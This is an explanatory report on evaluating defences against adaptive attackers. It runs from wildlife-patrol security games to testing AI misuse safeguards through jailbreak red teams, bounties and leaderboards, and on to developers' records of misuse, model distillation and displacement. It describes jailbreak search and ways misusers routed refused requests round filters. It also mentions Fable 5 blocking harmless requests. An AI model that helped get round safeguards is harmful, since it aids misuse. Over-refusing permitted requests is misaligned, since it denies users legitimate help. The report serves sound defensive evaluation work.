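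One reason was that players in the first round had seen only a limited range of coverage levels. The researchers had to guess how people would respond to other levels, and based new patrols on that guess. The robust version had the same problem, because it guarded only against kinds of attacker already in the data.

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) explains how a model can predict attacks accurately and still produce a poor defence. Data on many attacks under a few patrol plans cannot replace data on attacks under varied plans. The paper also shows that the amount of data needed to learn SUQR grows roughly as *T* log *T*, where *T* is the number of targets. Going from 25 targets to 50 would require about 2.4 times as much data.

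Players also reacted to their own results. After a successful attack, 75 percent chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 percent after a failure. Kar and colleagues built this into a new model, SHARP, which raises the predicted appeal of cells like those where attacks succeeded and lowers it for cells like those where they failed. Because early data are limited, this adjustment has a quarter of its full strength after the first round and reaches full strength after the fourth.

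SHARP also accounts for how people misjudge probabilities. Players behaved as if high chances of meeting a ranger were higher than the map showed, and low or medium chances were lower. SUQR had not corrected for this, so it implied that players were attracted to heavily patrolled cells.

SHARP did better than the other methods in every round, though its second-round lead over maximin could be small (−0.10 compared with −0.18 in the first park mentioned above). This is good evidence that a model can allow for adaptation without heavy early losses. But the map gave players the exact odds, which real poachers have to work out for themselves. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to success and failure, not how long they take to discover a patrol pattern.

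### Preparing for some attackers but not all

A defender can also judge a plan by its regret, which is how much better the defender would have done with the best plan for the attacker who turned up. Under minimax regret, the defender chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. This is usually less cautious than maximin, because the defender doesn't give up much against other attackers to do slightly better against one who would do serious damage under any plan.

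Suppose the attacker in the two-target game could be anyone from a random chooser to a perfect one. The best plan against a random chooser is to stay at A, which loses 1.5 on average. The best plan against a perfect attacker is maximin, which loses 2 against either, so its largest regret is 0.5, against the random chooser. Staying at A has a regret of 1 against the perfect attacker. Covering A seven days in nine loses 1.83 against the random chooser and 2.33 against the perfect attacker, a regret of one third in each case. No other plan has a smaller maximum regret, but this one no longer guarantees the defender a loss of at most 2.

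Xu and colleagues applied this idea to wildlife patrols in 2021 with a method called MIRROR. One program looks for the best patrols against a list of possible poachers, and another looks for the kind of poacher who would produce the most regret under the current plan. Each adds its answers to the list until neither can improve much. In simulations based on Queen Elizabeth National Park, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, and its lead grew as the planning period lengthened. Most of the other methods were not designed to minimise regret, so this measure put them at a disadvantage. The simulations also assumed that the researchers knew the form of the poachers' response and were unsure only of some of its parameters.

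*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of AI behind many image generators, to produce plausible maps of poaching. The planner then prepares for the worst poaching pattern within a set distance of the model's predictions. To find it, the method multiplies the probability of each map by exp(−*γU*), where *U* is the defender's payoff if that map is correct and *γ* is the degree of caution. If two maps are equally likely and have payoffs of 10 and 8, a *γ* of 0.5 raises the probability of the worse one to 73 percent.

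Planning cautiously, instead of trusting the diffusion model completely, reduced average regret by 62 to 74 percent and worst-case regret by 59 to 79 percent, on synthetic data and on records from Murchison Falls. Both plans used the same diffusion model, so the gain came from better planning rather than better predictions. Too much caution also increased regret, because the planner then prepared for poaching unlike anything in the records. The researchers chose the level of caution that did best on held-out data. In those data, the poaching locations don't change when the patrols do, so the test covers errors in the model but not poachers who respond to the new plan.

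### When is it worth exploiting a habit?

All these methods lie between planning for one attacker and planning for every possible attacker. How far a defender should go towards the worst case depends on how fast attackers learn, how much data there is and how much harm one failure does.

In the two-target game, covering A seven days in nine loses 0.04 less per attack than maximin against attackers with a *λ* of 0.5, but 0.33 more once they learn to choose the better target every time. It is therefore the better plan only if attackers who haven't learned make at least about eight attacks for each attack by one who has. That could be true of poachers who rarely notice a change in patrols. It is less likely for drivers like those in Rajasthan, who learned to avoid fixed checkpoints within two weeks, or for a terrorist group that may study a port for months before its only attack. A defender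 who can tell when attackers have adapted can return to maximin, but needs frequent attacks to notice the change in time.

Supporters of modelling rightly say that a defender with good data can do better than maximin, but a defender with only a little data can do worse. The first round of each of Kar and colleagues' experiments produced between 42 and 49 choices, and most of the plans based on them did worse than maximin, which used no data. An airport with no attacks on record would have to base its model on expert opinion or on laboratory experiments with volunteers.

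The severity of a failure matters because exploiting attackers' habits often brings benefits slowly, while the losses can come all at once. A park that loses more animals in one season may make up for it later with better patrols, but Kar and colleagues warn that some animal populations won't recover and that rangers may stop trusting the software after heavy early losses. At a port, one successful attack could outweigh years of small improvements. But if the feared attacker never comes, a defender using maximin is worse off every day for having prepared for it.

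### Reporting a curve

The plans rank differently against different attackers, which a single score can't show. The table gives the defender's average loss per attack in the two-target game.

| Time spent at A | Random attacker (*λ* = 0) | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 2 | Perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1.50 | 2.45 | 2.86 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Seven days in nine | 1.83 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 2.33 |
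| Two days in three (maximin) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An evaluator who tested only random attackers would choose the fixed patrol, which is the worst of the three plans against every other attacker in the table. Testing only at 0.5 would favour the middle plan, and testing at 1 or above would favour maximin. Averaging the columns would also produce a winner, but the evaluator would first have to decide how likely each attacker was. If evaluators publish the whole curve, readers can estimate those likelihoods themselves and see how each plan performs if their estimates are wrong.

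An and colleagues published such a curve for PROTECT, with the attacker's *λ* on the horizontal axis. Kar and colleagues' round-by-round results form another, with the attacker's experience on that axis. Evaluators could also vary how much the attacker can see.

A curve over *λ* can still miss the most harmful attacker. In a zero-sum game, the perfect attacker is the most harmful, but under the Stackelberg plan in the three-target example, the most harmful is any attacker who picks the first target. Evaluators should therefore calculate the worst case separately, without assuming a model of how attackers choose.

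They should also mark which parts of the curve come from experiments with people. Nguyen and colleagues estimated a *λ* of 0.77 for online workers and 0.91 for the intelligence experts, in games with payoffs on roughly the same scale as PROTECT's. PROTECT's curve runs up to a *λ* of 6, so if those values carry over, most of it describes attackers who choose more consistently than either group.

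## How are AI misuse safeguards tested against attackers who adapt?

The developer of an AI model can invite testers to attack the real system every day, let them try thousands of times to get harmful help, and count how often they succeed. An airport can't do this, and the Coast Guard's mock attackers could only give their opinion of a port's defences.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides misuse safeguards into three groups: those that control what the model does, such as training it to refuse harmful requests; those that keep dangerous users out; and those that keep existing safeguards working as new attacks appear. Developers usually combine several safeguards. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes refusal training, classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is producing it, and automated checks for suspicious patterns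 across conversations. A jailbreak is a way past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in an area such as cyberattacks.

### Why a fixed list goes out of date

The simplest test is to send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the refusals. Once people know the list, developers can tune their defences to it and attackers can avoid it. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because developers fix the ones that circulate widely. A high score may therefore show only that a developer has kept up with old attacks.

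*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study in which most of twelve published defences failed against attacks designed for them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used automated attacks to try to make these two newer models comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but most of the successful ones adapted to the model's answers.

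Fixed lists of prompts can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that its fixed prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so lower scores for those models are expected. Suppose two models each fail on a different 100 of 1,000 prompts. A tester who keeps only the prompts that beat the old model will score the old model at 0 percent and the new one at 100 percent, although they are equally strong.

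OpenAI partly addresses this by taking half the prompts from an attacker program that it did not use in training. It also runs a separate test in which attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers. Both tests cover only the model, without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround it in normal use.

### The UK principles

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recommends that developers assess their safeguards in five steps. A developer first states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, then lists the safeguards it will use. Next, it gathers evidence that they work, for example from red teams, and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute recommends that outsiders gather or review the evidence, and sees value in publishing the developer's justification,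 with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement that can be tested. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks". No safeguard prevents all misuse, so a developer also has to decide how much resistance is enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of one way to set that threshold.

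### From red team hours to an estimate of harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The attackers in the example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, each of whom spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

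Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers from the model with its safeguards on, and the developer plots how many requests each tester fulfils against the hours spent. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the model would give without safeguards.

The developer measures account bans separately, since a tester who keeps losing accounts has less time to look for other weaknesses. When the system would have banned a tester, it sends a notice and adds time to the tester's record instead. A second red team estimates how much time to add by testing how hard it is to return after a ban.

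The developer combines these results into *E*(*r*), the time needed to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. If a novice can make *Q* requests a week to an unprotected model, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* weeks. The safeguards add *E*(*r*) weeks before the novice has the same chance of success:

*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) weeks) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* weeks)

The expected harm per year is

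*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people keep trying. The developer calculates *R* with the protected model and subtracts the harm expected if the model did not exist. (The paper's formula for that baseline uses the success curve for the unprotected model, presumably by mistake, since no safeguarded model could then appear to add any risk.)

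Suppose there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of damage. With an unprotected model, a novice who works for 12 weeks has a 10 percent chance of success, and one who stops earlier has none. Safeguards increase the time needed from 12 weeks to 20, and fewer people are willing to continue that long.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Novices who continue that long | Attempts that succeed | Harm per year | Harm the model adds |
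|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | – | – | 0.5% | $50 million | – |
| Model without safeguards | 12 | 40% | 4% | $400 million | $350 million |
| Model with safeguards | 20 | 15% | 1.5% | $150 million | $100 million |
| Safeguards after someone shares a universal jailbreak | 13 | 37% | 3.7% | $370 million | $320 million |

The last row shows why testing before release is not enough. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example keeps a red team working after release, pays people who report jailbreaks, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In their example simulation, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appears, because novices need time to use it. A one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days.

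### Assumptions behind the estimate

The red team measures only how much time the safeguards add. The estimate of how long novices will keep trying comes from a survey of experts, as the values of the airport terminals did for ARMOR. In the example above, if 30 percent of novices rather than 15 percent would continue for 20 weeks, the harm added by the protected model would rise from $100 million to $250 million, even though the red team results would be the same.

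The calculation also treats the number of attempts as fixed. This assumption is cautious if safeguards discourage people from starting, but not if news of an easy jailbreak attracts people who would not otherwise have tried. The calculation does not count harm displaced to another company's model.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can make all of them conservative. They also warn that very conservative estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily.

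Other assumptions are that the test requests represent what real attackers would ask, that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use, and that the testers are more capable than the novices they stand in for, with at least the same resources. The imaginary developer pays testers well for successes and doesn't hire people who own shares in the company. Apart from the routine fixes that any discovered jailbreak would receive, it doesn't train the safeguards on the red team's attempts, because that could make them effective only against the testers.

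Adam Gleave, who runs the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says account bans are weak for now and suggests requiring a minimum deposit to make new accounts more expensive (*Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution podcast, 2026). If he is right, a realistic safety case would assume that each ban delays an attacker only briefly.

### Red teams and bounties in 2026

Developers hire red teams and run bounty programmes that pay outsiders for jailbreaks. SC Media reported the results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Decoder and the security company Penligent described the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two OpenAI models.

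| Safeguards tested | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on specific tasks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Private bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Fable 5's safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 | 10a Labs, a security firm | 20 hours | No help with ransomware |
| GPT-5.5, cyber | UK AI Security Institute | 6 hours | A universal jailbreak |
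| GPT-5.6, cyber | UK AI Security Institute | Several rounds | A universal jailbreak in every round, some within hours |

OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That figure shows how much effort went into the search, but the institute's testers still found universal jailbreaks within hours.

Fable 5's results looked much better, but three days after Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, the US government restricted it over a cybersecurity jailbreak. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic addressed the problem and restored access on July 1. SecurityWeek describes another reported jailbreak of Fable 5 that Anthropic denied was one, so a count of zero jailbreaks depends partly on who decides what qualifies.

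After testers break a safeguard, developers usually fix the flaw and try the same attack again. OpenAI did this for the attacks on GPT-5.6, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. For GPT-5.5, a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. Repeating a known attack shows whether that attack still works, but to learn whether the defence as a whole has improved, testers have to look for a new attack and record how long it takes to find. The institute broke GPT-5.6 in every round, so the fixes between rounds had not made new jailbreaks rare.

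Over a longer period, the safeguards have improved. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that the time to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. This 42-fold increase is consistent with the roughly 40-fold improvement that UKTN (2025) reported from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute had still broken every system it tested.

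### What does a clean result prove?

Suppose testers attack a safeguard for 3,000 hours and never break it. If breaks follow a Poisson process with a constant rate of *λ* an hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is exp(−*λT*), which falls to 5 percent when *λT* is about 3. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about one break per 1,000 hours. Testers in Fable 5's public bounty found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,000 hours, which supports an upper limit of about one per 333 hours.

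Such a limit allows many breaks after release. If 500 people each spend 10 hours a week looking for jailbreaks, one success per 1,000 hours would mean five a week. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 within three days was therefore compatible with the clean result of its bounty.

The limit also applies only to testers like those in the programme. If 1 in 100 people with an interest in jailbreaking could break a safeguard within a day, a programme with 50 randomly chosen testers would have a 61 percent chance of including nobody who could. Total testing hours also don't show how long each person worked. If every break takes one person 50 hours of work, 300 testers who spend 10 hours each will find nothing in 3,000 hours, while one attacker working full-time will succeed in just over a week.

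Counting attempts instead of hours doesn't solve this. Zero successes in 100,000 independent attempts would put the success rate below about 3 in 100,000, but attempts in a bounty programme often aren't independent, because people try small variations on the same idea. The calculation also applies only to the defence as it stood during the test. If the developer changes a classifier to reduce false alarms, the earlier hours of testing no longer count as evidence about the new version.

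### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that developers mostly measure their safeguards privately and against their own standards. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI instead ran the same attacks on four companies' models in July 2026. They combined 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

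The researchers first tried each attack on 8 harmful requests in each of five areas: biology, chemistry, explosives, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in an area, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on the full set of 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the full set in one area. This definition is looser than Clymer and colleagues', which requires answers as good as an unprotected model's.

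| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be luck. But a model that resisted all 1,000 random attacks could still be vulnerable to up to about 0.3 percent of possible attacks. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 of them might work.

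The AI Security Leaderboard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, because its researchers wanted a minimum standard that any developer could meet with known defences. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". GPT-5.6, for example, withstood all 1,500 fixed attacks but not the UK institute's testers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

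The leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks too. When the researchers compared their automated graders with human judgements on 600 responses, the graders missed 23.6 percent of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the failures. If those errors are spread evenly, an attack that works on 90 percent of requests would score only 69 percent and fail to qualify. In biology the graders missed 33 percent of successes, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, because ten biology attacks did qualify against the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues say the errors don't affect the comparison between models. That is reasonable for such large gaps, but a count of zero jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber, where the graders missed 11.4 percent.

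The ranking matters most to an attacker who can choose between models. Strong safeguards at two companies will barely delay that attacker if a third company's model costs $58 to break. A single model's safeguards can also be stronger in some areas than in others. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, an improvement on Grok 4.3, but it had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more in the other four areas.

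Other rankings are hard to combine with this one. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put Grok 4.7 High third, with 93.31 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 first, with 98.00, but they cover different model versions and use different tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, acknowledges that its own early jailbreak benchmark tests only single exchanges in English, keeps the models' names secret and has graders that are not yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions.

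### Which measures remain useful?

| Measure | Example | Use when attackers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals on a fixed list | 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra | Checks that old attacks stay fixed |
| Success rate of adaptive attacks | 4.7% after one attempt, 63% after 100 | Good, if reported for several numbers of attempts |
| Time to first break | 6 hours for GPT-5.5 | Good, until someone shares the break |
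| Cost | $58 for Grok 4.5 | Good for comparing models, but depends on the attacker's tools |
| Skill needed | Weeks of work by an expert | Good, until someone makes the break easy to use |
| Reusability | Universal or limited to one task | Shows how many attackers can benefit from one break |

The figures in the second row come from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues. They concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse. If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. The real figure was 63 percent, so some targets must have been much harder than others, which neither the single-attempt figure nor the 100-attempt figure would have shown alone. OpenAI's adaptive test of GPT-6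 Astra also covers repeated attempts, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt in a given budget.

An adaptive test doesn't always find a weakness. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that applies fixed rules to an agent's actions. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and an attack designed with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. They tested only one small model and one kind of adaptive attack, so a stronger attacker might still get through.

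Time, cost and skill all measure what it took to break a safeguard the first time. If an expert needs 100 hours to find a jailbreak for one narrow task, the next attacker with a different task may need another 100. If the expert instead finds a universal jailbreak in that time and 1,000 people use it, the work averages six minutes per person. Reusability therefore matters more than the other measures once attackers share what they find.

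Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily attackers can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating regardless of its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. Finding it would have been dangerous before anyone knew of the flaw, but adds nothing now that every scanner detects it. A jailbreak's score can also rise quickly, because it gets no points for being easy to obtain while it is secret, but full points once someone publishes it.

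None of these measures penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score best on all of them. Anthropic made Fable 5 block some harmless cybersecurity requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. Evaluators should report such false alarms alongside every measure of resistance, because a developer can improve either one by worsening the other.

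### Attackers who modify the model

All these tests assume that the attacker uses the model as its developer runs it. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and others let customers train a model further. Wei and colleagues argue in *The "Bubble" of Risk* that a safety test should then cover everything an attacker could cheaply turn the model into. With about $36 of computing, they improved an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 percent. They recommend plotting performance against the attacker's computing budget, because a single score describes only an attacker who doesn't modify the agent.

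The hypothetical developer in the UK safety case can ban users, update classifiers daily and withdraw the model if a jailbreak spreads. A developer who has published the weights can't do any of this to copies that other people run, so the month that the case allows for a response offers no protection. Testers of such a model would have to give the red team the weights and a computing budget from the start, and the result would have to hold for as long as people kept copies.

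Current open-weight models do badly even by ordinary measures. Davies reports they are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Gleave says a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-protected closed models, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight one. Gleave expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models. The first version of FAR.AI's leaderboard leaves out open-weight models while the group works out a fair standard for testing them.

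## What do records of AI misuse after release reveal?

Red teams attack a model at its developer's invitation. Evidence about real misusers comes mostly from the developer's own records after release: the accounts it bans, the requests its filters block and the cases it chooses to publish. Like the number of finds in rangers' logs, the number of bans depends on where and how hard the developer looked, as well as on how much misuse there was.

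### What developers count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from break-ins by Russian spies to a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical, so they don't show which kinds of misuse are most common.

OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and covert influence operations, in which people try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. Later reports cover Russian and Iranian operations and an attempt to copy OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic, Google has also published a tracker of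 attempts to copy models.

Neither Anthropic's September report nor OpenAI's June report gives a rate of misuse, the number of conversations searched or an estimate of what investigators missed. The nearest thing is Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This is more informative than a collection of striking cases because it covers a fixed period and a defined group of users. But the search included only people whose affiliation Anthropic could identify, and the company doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts it considered concerning.

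Percentages in such reports describe the misuse that was caught, which may differ from misuse overall. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 560 (about 67 percent) had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. If Anthropic caught half of the accounts that used AI this way but only a quarter of the others, because their requests looked more innocent, the bans would imply 1,120 accounts in the first group and 1,088 in the second. Offensive tools would then involve about half of the misusing accounts rather than two thirds.

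### How the cases came to light

Anthropic's own detection systems and investigators found seven of the nine influence operations it describes. Outside tips led it to the other two. A research group that tracks Russian mercenaries pointed to an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned of people in Kenya who had come back to its platform after a ban. Without those tips, Anthropic might have missed both operations.

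Investigators often find one case of misuse by following up another. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how OpenAI began by looking into some AI-written social media posts and uncovered a much larger Russian campaign built around a fake think tank. This is a sensible way to investigate, but it concentrates the records around cases already found, much as patrols return to places where they have found snares.

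Other misuse is hard to recognise from any single request. A buyer in Moscow used Claude to look up suppliers and draft price enquiries for goods with both military and civilian uses, and Anthropic says each request looked mundane. The dating apps' instructions to Claude read like ordinary role-play, but in two weeks about 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Some attackers used stolen customer credentials, so their activity looked like the customer's.

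Anthropic found no misuse of its best-protected models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model. Strong safeguards may explain this, but Fable was generally available for only about two of the nine months Anthropic's report covers, and misusers who expected it to refuse could have used other models.

### Coming back, splitting up and moving on

A ban may achieve little by itself, as the chikungunya case shows. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, and the operator returned within days. Within weeks, the operator was developing the platform from new accounts under new identities and had changed it so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead. The software had a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic's filter would then have blocked fewer of these requests, even though the research continued.

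Some misusers spread their work over many accounts from the start. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Others divide the work among different companies' models. The dating apps used Claude for conversation, another model to suggest replies for the few real people involved, and a third to make pictures. OpenAI had already described this trend in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which reports that a returning operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators.

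When a model refuses a request, the user may change it or carry on without the model. One operator asked Claude to name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, which could have exposed them to arrest or worse. Claude declined, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The reports also mentioned Chinese models running on the organisation's own computers, where no developer could filter requests or ban users. OpenAI knows about this only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

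Safeguards limited how much Claude helped one researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's biology filters blocked such work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, which helped mainly with clerical tasks, data analysis and study design. Anthropic estimates that a more capable model would have helped much more. That is the company's own judgement, but it describes a benefit of the filters that counting bans would not measure.

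### Copying models through their outputs

The most thoroughly counted misuse is unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation requires a huge number of requests, which makes it easier to detect than a single dangerous question. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic describes a prompt that looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

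The September report attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The totals cover different periods, so the last column shows daily averages, assuming that "May to July" means all 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
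| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's campaign looks about half the size of Moonshot's in total, but it was more than three times as large per day. These figures include only the traffic that Anthropic recognised.

The companies adapted too. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools of fraudulent accounts, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, and Anthropic says they did so expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement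 because it includes the reason for the move.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued an advisory about distillation campaigns. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

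Five companies appear on both the agencies' list of six and Anthropic's list of seven. If the lists were independent, the estimated total would be about 8.4 companies (7 × 6 / 5), so the eight already listed would be nearly all of them. But the lists probably overlap because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities, so the estimate is likely too low.

Chinese officials dispute the accusation. PC Gamer reported that the embassy in Washington called an earlier White House memo on the subject "pure slander", and Reuters reported in November that officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The US agencies agree that the technique is legitimate, but object that the companies used it without permission, through misused accounts and disguised traffic. The defense that distillation is common therefore doesn't answer the evidence about fraudulent accounts.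 That evidence doesn't show how much the companies gained, which Just Security notes is difficult for outsiders to measure. Anthropic's own research found that large improvements can take fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so blocking half the requests might reduce the benefit by much less than half.

### When misuse moves to another model

Suppose 100 people misuse a model, each causing one unit of harm, and a new safeguard stops 80 of them. Twenty give up and 60 switch to another company's model. If the alternative is a fraction *a* as useful for causing harm, total harm falls from 100 to

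20 + 60*a*

Harm falls to 38 if the alternative is 30 percent as useful, but only to 74 if it is 90 percent as useful. In both cases, the developer sees misuse of its own model fall by 80 percent.

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, argues that safeguards on hosted models are modestly effective, but that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which are already good enough for many harmful purposes. He therefore recommends focusing on the effects of misuse. His argument is strongest for work such as writing propaganda, which doesn't need the best model. The bird flu case suggests that it is weaker for tasks that only the best models can do. Rescorla says the best Chinese models, which are also the best open ones, have historically lagged behind the leading models by about six months to a year. During that time, a safeguard on a new model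 can prevent harm that no open model would make possible, though the safeguard becomes less useful as open models catch up.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can shorten that lag. Anthropic warns that its safeguards don't carry over to a model that another company distills from Claude. A filter that blocks misuse of Claude might therefore prevent less harm over time, because some misusers can get similar help from a copy.

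Switching to another company's product doesn't always mean switching to another model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and shown the customers Claude's answers. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, thought Moonshot's Kimi model was analysing camera footage of a person under surveillance, when Claude was doing it. If asked in a survey which model they used, this customer would have said Kimi, and the answer would have been wrongly counted as displacement.

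### Restricting a model to vetted users

Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

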